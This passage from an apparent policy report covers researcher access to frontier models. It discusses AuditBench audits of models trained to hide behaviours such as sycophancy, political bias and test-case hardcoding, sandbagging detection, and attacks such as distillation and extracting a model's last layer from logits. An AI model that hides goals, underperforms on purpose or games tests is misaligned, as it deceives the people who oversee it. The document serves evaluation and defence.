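In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made 56 models by combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

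The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had | Needs internals? | Success rate |
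|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three ways to control the text the model continues | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

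The three best tools were all black-box, but white-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate with five white-box tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

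In one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found that behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a model that describes activations in words. But it also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so access to the model's internals was useful but not necessary.

Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find it. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

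These black-box tools need more than a chat page. The investigator has to control the raw text that the model continues, including whose turn it is to speak. A developer could grant this control without giving access to weights or activations. In this comparison, the control was more useful than that access, but only when a helper model used it well. Without a helper, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

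The agent could fail to use white-box evidence too. One model wrote code that gave the answers to the test cases instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help, so the ranking of the tools could change.

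The benchmark also includes no honest models and allows ten guesses, so unlike the sandbagging game, it doesn't measure false alarms. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Neither deeper access nor better prompting solved those cases.

### Estimating a one-in-100,000 behaviour

Sampling is a poor way to find behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies. If p is the probability of the behaviour and n the number of independent replies, the chance of seeing it zero times is

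(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np)

| Replies sampled | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If a behaviour appears in one of every 100,000 replies, an evaluator who reads 10,000 replies will probably not see it. A service that produces ten million replies a day would have about 100 cases a day. Measuring the rate takes even more replies than detecting the behaviour. The typical relative error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of replies and p is the rate, so an error of 10% requires around 100 cases, or ten million replies.

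With logits, an evaluator may need only one query to estimate the probability of a rare mistake. Suppose an agent must answer "yes" or "no" to a payment request, and "yes" is the wrong answer. If almost all the probability is on "no" and the logit for "yes" is 11.5 lower, then at a temperature of 1 the probability of "yes" is about exp(−11.5), or 1 in 100,000. For a longer text, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it, so three tokens with probabilities of 1/100, 1/10 and 1/100 have a joint probability of 1 in 100,000. An API that returns only the few most likely tokens may leave out the one the evaluator needs.

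Charnock and colleagues write that logits can allow more accurate estimates than sampling does. That is clearly true for the probability of an exact output after a fixed prompt, but not in some other cases. A threat, for example, can be worded in countless ways, and logits give the probability of one wording at a time. The evaluator can't add up the probabilities of every wording, so they would have to go back to sampling.

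Logits also don't help much when the rare event happens before the final answer. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes "yes" certain and all the others make it impossible. An evaluator who reads the logits for 10,000 random prompts still has a 90% chance of missing it. The same problem arises if the model first writes a chain of thought and only one chain in 100,000 leads to "yes".

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are rare because few prompts produce them. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and looked for single output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find many of these tokens.

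One approach uses gradients to search for prompts that are more likely to trigger the output, then corrects the estimate for the higher rate this produces. For example, if the search makes triggers 1,000 times as common, each case counts as one-thousandth of a case. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 100 times in 10,000 runs. Those 100 cases would count as 0.1 of a case, and 0.1 in 10,000 is the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

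Another approach is to record activations from ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts, and combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and the gradient search usually did better than recombination.

Each method can also fail. If the gradient search finds no trigger, it returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method treats the two parts of each record as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombination method errs mainly by overestimating.

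One proposed method reaches the rare event in stages, for example as five steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it erred toward overestimates. These methods have so far worked only on tiny models and single tokens, so the results don't show that an evaluator could use them on a frontier model.

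Researchers can also extrapolate from ordinary tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a given bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

### Access, tools and skill

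Deeper access helped most when the evaluator had a specific question and a suitable tool. Fine-tuning can show that a model still has knowledge it no longer reveals, or restore performance it was holding back. Evaluators can use logits to calculate the probability of an exact output. There is much weaker evidence that access to internals helps in an open-ended search for unknown behaviour. In *AuditBench*, adding a helper model to text completion raised the success rate by about 23 points with no change in access. The white-box tools added about 7 points on average, and only on the easiest group of models.

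Planted faults may make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, so a fault that developed gradually over ordinary training could be harder to find. A developer asked for activations can reasonably ask whether the evaluator's tool has found a known fault in a similar model. An evaluator with only a chat page has good reason to ask for control of the raw text, and for fine-tuning access if they want to rule out an ability.

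Casper and colleagues also concluded that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors used. The later experiments support this. The *AuditBench* agent that could only chat with the models missed the hidden behaviour in almost two-thirds of its runs, although every model had one. If an auditor using a similar method finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

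## What can be stolen, leaked or misused at each level of access?

Each permission a developer grants gives someone another way to copy the model, leak information about it or use it to cause harm. In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs.
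- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods or data to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains a legitimate user's password or access key.
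- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

The main difference between a jailbreak and manipulation is that a jailbreak's effect ends with the session, while manipulation changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

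Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. H marks access that is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. M means the access helps noticeably, L means its contribution is limited or indirect, and a dash means the risk does not apply.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
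|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
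| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access to internals the riskiest type overall and give it the most high ratings. Someone who can change the weights can remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. But this category covers very different permissions. The high rating for manipulation fits someone who can edit the public model much better than it fits a researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy that other users never receive. That researcher could still train the copy to stop refusing requests and then use it to cause harm.

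Hurel and colleagues give querying and evaluation results the lowest overall risk. However, they rate querying as high risk for jailbreaks, and evaluation results as high risk for accidental exposure, since the results can list a model's known weaknesses. Configuration has no high ratings but is ranked as riskier overall than either, so the overall ranking seems to rest partly on judgement.

An H also doesn't mean that an attack is likely or would do much damage. A jailbreak that works for one session and the permanent loss of the weights can have the same rating. The rows are broad too. Querying covers replies, logits and raw chains of thought, so a developer can't use the matrix to estimate how much risk it would add by giving researchers logits as well as replies.

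The ratings draw on published research, public incident reports and consultation with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. RUSI held three online workshops as part of the project between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive", and they don't describe how individual experts scored each cell or how much the experts disagreed. Google supported the project and has a commercial interest in how people judge these risks, although the report doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. The matrix is most useful as a checklist of what could go wrong.

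### Copying a model through its outputs

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar replies. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or source code. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In the matrix, distillation counts as model theft when someone uses it to copy another company's model without permission.

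Token probabilities can make each query more useful to the student, because they also show how the teacher rated the tokens it didn't pick.

In 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI was alleging abuse of its API, not a break-in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

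Anthropic later accused at least seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used that reasoning to fine-tune its own Qwen models.

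Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies and said that these had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims unfounded and said that distillation is common across the industry.

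The alleged campaigns used commercial routes. The agencies list APIs, cloud providers, resellers, proxy services and shared premium subscriptions. Some companies have also bought logs of other people's conversations with the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Closing research programmes would not have blocked any of these routes.

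Research access could still help someone distil a model. An evaluator looking for a rare behaviour might collect a million replies, which is less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But if those replies include raw chains of thought, they contain the kind of material that Alibaba allegedly had to trick Claude into producing. A thief who broke into the evaluator's storage could take it without querying the model. A developer that grants access to raw reasoning therefore has good reason to ask how the evaluator will store the transcripts and when it will delete them.

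### What logits reveal about a model's size

Logits can reveal a model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token between layers. Wider models usually have more weights, so width is a clue to the model's size. In 2024, the developers of the leading closed models kept such details secret.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that a model's last layer turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one. If g is the list of hidden values just before the last layer, and W is the table of weights in that layer, the logits are

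z = W · g

The list g has one number for each unit of width, and z has one for each token in the vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens but widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore computes all 32,000 logits from the same few thousand numbers in g.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Its last layer takes two hidden values, a and b, and computes the five logits as a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a + b.

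| Prompt | Hidden values (a, b) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

The third row of logits is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also give a combination of those two rows, such as twice the first minus the second. An outsider who sees only the logits can therefore work out that there are only two independent rows. The number of independent rows is called the rank. The rank can never be more than the model's width, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals the width.

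Carlini and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the entire last layer of both for less than $20 in total, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the logits. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo too, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but didn't try it. OpenAI had permitted the tests, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

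No company's API gave out complete lists of logits. The team inferred them by using two options that OpenAI and Google offered, which let users view token probabilities and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that both companies responded by limiting how users could combine the two options. This made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users adjust token scores, so the attack didn't work on its models.

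The leak was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer, because calculations in earlier layers don't follow the same simple pattern. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning that layer.

A developer could use the same mathematics to give evaluators some logits without revealing the model's width. In the earlier example of the payment request, the evaluator needs only the logits for "yes" and "no". Those logits form two columns, so their rank can't exceed two, whatever the model's width. The developer would have to keep the choice of tokens fixed, because an evaluator who could ask about different tokens each time might gradually assemble the full list of logits.

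The developer could also add random noise to the logits, but this would make them less useful for estimating small probabilities. If noise changes the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by 0.5, the estimated probability of a rare "yes" changes by a factor of about 1.6.

Deeper access could reveal more. An outsider with a complete list of activations from between two layers can find the model's width by counting them. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could also help someone recover parts of a model or even its weights. Earlier researchers used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues say such methods don't scale to commercial language models, so stealing a whole frontier model this way remains hypothetical.

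### Losing the weights

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a language model it had not released to the public. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that it had distributed LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model.

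Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta didn't intend to publish the weights, but whoever uploaded them may well have done so deliberately. Meta had vetted the model's recipients but had few ways to control what happened to the copies.

The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against sending out copies of a closed model, but much weaker evidence against de facto white-box access, because researchers then have no copy of the weights to upload.

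### Commercial secrets and public safety

Developers give both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. As Carlini and colleagues note, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited both when it withheld the model's size and architecture. The distinction matters because different people bear the losses. The developer loses an advantage if a competitor learns a model's width, but if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who never agreed to the risk. A contract can entitle the developer to compensation for a leak, but it does little for patients harmed in an attack.

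Theft of a model's weights is the most serious safety reason to limit access, because nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer can close an account or repair a filter on its own servers, but neither affects a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever has that copy can also remove the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals based on another open model. WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware.

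A helpful-only model can be misused without being stolen. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. The evaluator would need only permission to send prompts, so securing the weights wouldn't prevent the misuse. The developer would have to vet the evaluator or monitor the prompts. An evaluator who wants to measure how a model answers harmless questions doesn't need a helpful-only version.

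An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or examine its filters may learn how to get past its safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked findings could teach others to do the same. This danger shrinks once the developer fixes the weakness, so it partly depends on how fast the developer acts. Some other leaked material would stay dangerous despite software updates, such as test transcripts that contain hazardous information about specific pathogens.

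AI companies have both safety and commercial reasons to prevent distillation. Anthropic argues that an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Tom's Hardware points out that the American companies also want to protect a very large investment. Anthropic's safety argument is strongest when the copied ability is dangerous. Infobae reports an allegation that the Chinese company Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the model's defences were too strong. If a distilled model only became better at summarising documents, the loss would be mostly commercial.

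Leaked information about architecture and training methods would also mainly do commercial harm, though a rival could use it to build a dangerous model sooner. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

They also list the risk of reputational damage if a model's worrying behaviour becomes public. This is a weak reason to restrict access, because evaluations are often meant to find such behaviour. If a flaw is dangerous rather than just embarrassing, the developer may need time to fix it before anyone publishes it.

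RUSI's matrix combines harm to developers with harm to the public, whereas IST asked how access to models affects the risk to individuals, groups and society. A developer and a regulator could agree on every rating in RUSI's matrix and still disagree about whether to grant access, because the developer will also consider its own lost sales.

### How often have outside researchers caused a breach?

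LLaMA is the clearest documented case of a model leaking after its developer shared it with researchers. The other cases that Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate their categories mostly involve employees, customers, contractors or ordinary cybercrime. They acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluations.

In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This happened on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of the model.

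| Case | Who had access | What reportedly happened | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | The full weights appeared online | Hurel and colleagues |
| Google, charges in 2025 | An employee | He allegedly stole information about the systems Google uses to train AI | Hurel and colleagues |
| Anthropic fine-tuning guidance | A contractor | It left a folder open to anyone; no evidence of malicious use | Hurel and colleagues |
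| Cybercrime with Claude Code, 2025 | A customer | A criminal automated break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations | Hurel and colleagues |
| Distillation of Claude, reported in February 2026 | Holders of fraudulent accounts | Three companies held over 16 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor | An unauthorised group reached the model | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |

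None of these cases involves an evaluator leaking a closed model it had studied through a controlled interface. The contractor cases come closest, since contractors, like evaluators, are outside organisations with special access. Similarly weak security at an evaluator could cause the same problems.

Other threats exist only as scenarios. Tlaie and Farrell describe an evaluator who carelessly stores login details where others can find them, a disgruntled contractor who leaks confidential information, someone who accidentally publishes an access key, and a government that breaks into an evaluator's systems to steal weights. They grade each scenario by how capable an attacker would have to be and how much it depends on deliberate intent. An accidentally published key scores lowest on both scales. These scenarios are plausible, and similar incidents happen in other industries, but they aren't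 evidence that evaluators have caused such breaches.

The lack of documented cases is only modest evidence of safety. Companies disclose few incidents, and most evaluators have had too little access to leak anything very valuable. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes distinguishing existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely but don't estimate a rate. Even 100 deep-access evaluations without a breach would leave plenty of uncertainty, because if each had a 3% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

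Supporters of wider access can reply that ordinary customers and employees may pose more risk than a few vetted researchers. There are far more customers, developers know less about them, and the alleged distillation campaigns needed only the access that customers can buy. There are fewer employees, but some have deeper access than almost any evaluator. If 500 employees could already reach a model's weights, giving five equally trustworthy researchers the same access would raise the number of people who could steal the weights by only 1%. The added risk of theft should be smaller still if the researchers work through an interface that never releases the weights.

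This reply is fairly convincing for distillation and insider theft, but less so for helpful-only models, unreleased models and raw reasoning. Customers normally can't get these, so giving them to researchers adds a new risk. An evaluator may also have weaker security than the developer. If it stores sensitive findings about several companies' models, an attacker could steal them all in one break-in.

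How much an evaluator's weaker security matters depends on how well developers protect themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at roughly the third level of a scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level should disrupt attacks by cybercrime groups and insiders, but not by states. If a state can already steal the weights from the developer, the evaluator's weaker security adds little to the risk of theft by that state. As developers improve their defences, evaluators will become relatively easier targets.

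## How can access tiers be designed?

An access tier is a named set of permissions that a developer grants together under stated conditions. Tiers let a developer decide once what a vetted university team may do, instead of deciding again each time a team applies. The main proposals differ in what they sort into tiers: researchers, ways of using a model, evaluations, or whole AI systems. None of the proposals includes results from a trial, so the support for each design is mostly argument.

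### More trust, deeper access

Bucknall and Trager propose "differentiated access", in which a developer gives many researchers shallow access and reserves more sensitive forms for those it trusts more, perhaps after they sign confidentiality agreements. The developer may also ask researchers to show that they can protect what they receive. Greater trust raises the limit on the access a researcher may have, but each study still gets only the minimum it needs.

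Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API in which the more flexible kinds of fine-tuning would require both trust and a demonstrated need. Only the most trusted researchers would learn sensitive facts about a model, and they would have to keep those facts secret. Bucknall and Trager worry that even a model's size gives competitors a target to aim for. But under this secrecy rule, a researcher who finds that a flaw depends on size may be unable to publish the evidence.

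Access tiers leave the hardest decisions open, including who belongs in each tier, what counts as research, and how to choose fairly. Basing trust on past work favours established groups, because a new team needs access to build the record that would qualify it for access. A developer should also check honesty and security separately, since an applicant can have one without the other. An honest academic may keep transcripts on a badly protected laptop, while a company with excellent security may be working for a competitor.

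### Testing access before granting it

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, start from the access instead of the researcher. They call one way of using a model, such as chat or fine-tuning, an access style. They propose that developers adopt Responsible Access Policies, which would contain at least:

- tests of what the model can do under each access style
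- an assessment of the risks from each group of users
- advance commitments on when to grant or withdraw each style for each group.

Suppose a developer is considering fine-tuning access for universities. It gives the same hacking tasks to the ordinary model and to fine-tuned copies. If the ordinary model solves 20% and the copies solve 45%, fine-tuning adds 25 percentage points, since anyone with a chat account can already get the 20%. The developer also tests how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. It then considers what university researchers want to do and how much skill, time and money they have. It records the results in a grid of access styles and user groups.

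The developer would set its thresholds before testing and name the people responsible for the decision. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can first run a trial through a secure, closely monitored API. It can later extend or withdraw access, which Kembery and Reed call rolling forward and rolling back. They advise particular caution with model weights because access can't be withdrawn once someone has downloaded them.

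Developers have less room to improvise when they make commitments in advance. Kembery and Reed complain that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to "trusted parties" but did not define the term. They also point out that a developer can earn more from a kind of access that also helps malicious users.

Testing is the weak point, because a developer's own staff may not find everything a skilled outsider could do. Kembery and Reed expect modelling malicious users to be a significant challenge. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) add in *Position Paper* that the downstream effects of different access styles are not well understood. User groups are also broad. "Universities", for example, covers both a team with a secure laboratory and a student who shares passwords. A Responsible Access Policy can help a developer decide whether fine-tuning is too dangerous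 for a whole group, but it doesn't settle whether a particular study needs it.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in AL2.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it might fit | Minor updates; new models with low systemic risk | Releases with significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the results; tools that can support white-box access while protecting secrets |
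| Model access | Querying; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chains of thought; switching input and output filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data; a choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; full access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmless and harmful uses; the document that sets out intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the contents; how the developer selected the data and protected its safety |
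| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones, dangerous tendencies and elicitation techniques | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analyses of how well the safeguards work |
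| Safety measures | A list of measures; the filters' design and performance; the logic behind refusals | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data, including adversarial prompts; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives more access than its label, "black-box access and minimal information", suggests. It includes a model without refusal training and the option to turn off the filters, which together would be very useful to a criminal. It is also unclear how much longer AL2 lasts than AL1. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as too short for designing new tests and AL2 as longer, but list the same minimum time for both. In practice, AL2 mainly adds four kinds of model access.

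The three dimensions affect each other. An evaluator with a week to work probably won't get through hundreds of pages of documentation, so more information helps less when time is short. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples. But one dimension can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

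Charnock and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a menu. A developer can combine levels, such as AL2 model access with AL1 information, and choose differently for its next release. They think AL2 is feasible for developers now and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They based the levels on public accounts of current practice and their reading of the EU Code, and acknowledge that either could have led to errors.

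Like "grey-box access", the names of these levels can mean different things. Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 but fill them differently:

| Permission | In Charnock and colleagues' levels | In Hurel and colleagues' levels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chains of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Some activations | Not listed before AL3 | AL2 |
| Reading the weights | Not listed at any level | AL3 |

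### What a tier should depend on

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort whole AI systems into three tiers: learning, exploration and full-scale frontier AI. They consider a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. For example, a system with modest test scores could move up if it can acquire resources or create other agents. Higher tiers have fewer users, who must identify themselves and accept monitoring.

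As models become more capable, Toh and Jain's scheme therefore narrows access for users in general, while Charnock and colleagues' deepens it for evaluators. The two are compatible, since a developer has good reason to let fewer people use a more dangerous model and to give its evaluators deeper access. Toh and Jain allow for this by treating access for auditors and red-teamers as a separate class that both upper tiers require.

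A research tier can depend on at least four variables, but they shouldn't all affect the same decision:

- **The research question** should determine the permissions, even when the model is dangerous.
- **The researcher's trustworthiness and security** should determine whether they can hold sensitive material themselves or must work on the developer's systems.
- **The model's capability** should affect how strict the safeguards are and how confident the evaluator needs to be before anyone relies on the result.
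- **The sensitivity of each permission** should determine the conditions attached to it. Token probabilities for two fixed words need less protection than a helpful-only model.

Toh and Jain's rule of taking the highest tier is a reasonable starting point for choosing safeguards. For example, private medical records in the training data justify strict controls even if the researcher is honest and the model is weak. But using the same rule to set permissions would give researchers access they don't need.

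### Controls that go with a tier

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for each security risk. The table below regroups the controls that would apply to most research agreements.

| Control | What it involves | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Screening staff; assessing the evaluator's security before access begins | Developer and evaluator |
| Scoped credentials | An interface tailored to the agreed task; hardware keys and multifactor login | Developer |
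| Logging | Recording and reviewing sessions; watching for unusual activity | Developer and evaluator |
| Query review | Looking for suspicious patterns, such as systematic copying | Developer |
| Automatic expiry | Credentials that stop working on a set date | Developer |
| Closing access | Time limits in the contract; a termination checklist; a search for unused accounts | Developer and evaluator |
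| Data handling | Rules on storing, transferring and keeping transcripts; a duty to destroy data | Developer and evaluator |
| Disclosure | Prompt notice of breaches; reporting dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours; agreed handling of vulnerabilities | Developer and evaluator |

They do not rely on evaluators alone for any control. They also recommend that evaluators request only what their study needs, and that developers build systems that make it hard to extract anything more.

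These controls work at different stages of an attack. A hardware key makes a stolen password useless on its own. If an attacker gets in anyway, narrow credentials limit what they can reach, logs help the developer notice, and the expiry date limits how long they can stay. Contract terms mostly matter afterwards, when someone has to report the breach or pay for it.

Hurel and colleagues' list of controls has no row for model manipulation, although they consider write access the riskiest type. The list does include isolated fine-tuning as a protection against jailbreaks. Isolation would also stop a researcher's altered copy from reaching other users, but a developer should add its own checks for backdoors before reusing any altered model.

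Some controls can interfere with research. For example, logs show the developer what the evaluator is testing, so the developer could train the model to pass. One remedy is to have a "clean team" read the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses this term for staff who see confidential information but are kept out of competitive decisions. Here, the team would also need to be separate from the people who train the model.

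Evaluators who must destroy their data may be unable to answer later criticism. A fixed retention period would give reviewers time to check the results. Hurel and colleagues also propose strictly prohibiting data logging "in the style" of distillation, but a study of rare behaviour may need to store a million model replies. The contract could allow this storage but forbid training a model on the replies.

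Disclosure rules should require evaluators to tell the developer quickly if they find that a model can help make a weapon, and to keep dangerous details private. This doesn't mean evaluators need the developer's permission to publish an unfavourable conclusion. Hurel and colleagues also suggest legal protection for good-faith research, which would make evaluators less afraid to report what they find.

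### A request from start to finish

Suppose a British nonprofit evaluator suspects that an unreleased model is better at hacking than its scores suggest. The model solves 40% of 400 hacking challenges, less than its general programming ability would predict. This example is fictional, but the evaluator's method comes from the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran.

| Item | Agreement |
|---|---|
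| Question | Does the model score below its real ability on hacking challenges? |
| Method | Train it on a few solutions, then compare its improvement with an older model's |
| Permissions granted | Automated sampling from fixed versions with and without refusal training; filters off for the challenges; supervised fine-tuning on up to 16 examples; the same sampling and fine-tuning on the older model |
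| Permissions refused | Weights, activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; training data; filter design; raw chains of thought |
| Safeguards | Named staff with hardware keys; session logs read by a clean team; fine-tuned copies that stay on isolated servers until the developer deletes them; no training on the replies |
| End date | 27 November 2026, 20 business days after a start on 2 November |
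| Grounds for escalation | An improvement at least 10 points larger than the older model's, with a 95% interval above zero; or much lower scores when a prompt identifies the task as a test |

The evaluator first runs the challenges on the model with and without refusal training. It needs both versions because, as Taylor and colleagues warn, training a model not to refuse can accidentally teach it to underperform quietly instead.

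The evaluator then fine-tunes copies of the model on solved hacking challenges and tests them on the original 400. The limit of 16 examples comes from the game, where one example was enough. The examples have to resemble the test, because training on other kinds of tasks, or only against refusals, was ineffective in the game.

The older model provides a comparison, since honest models can also improve with training. Its developer and outside testers already know its abilities well. If a of the n challenges go from wrong to right after training, and b go from right to wrong, the improvement is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of about

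√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Improvement | Standard error |
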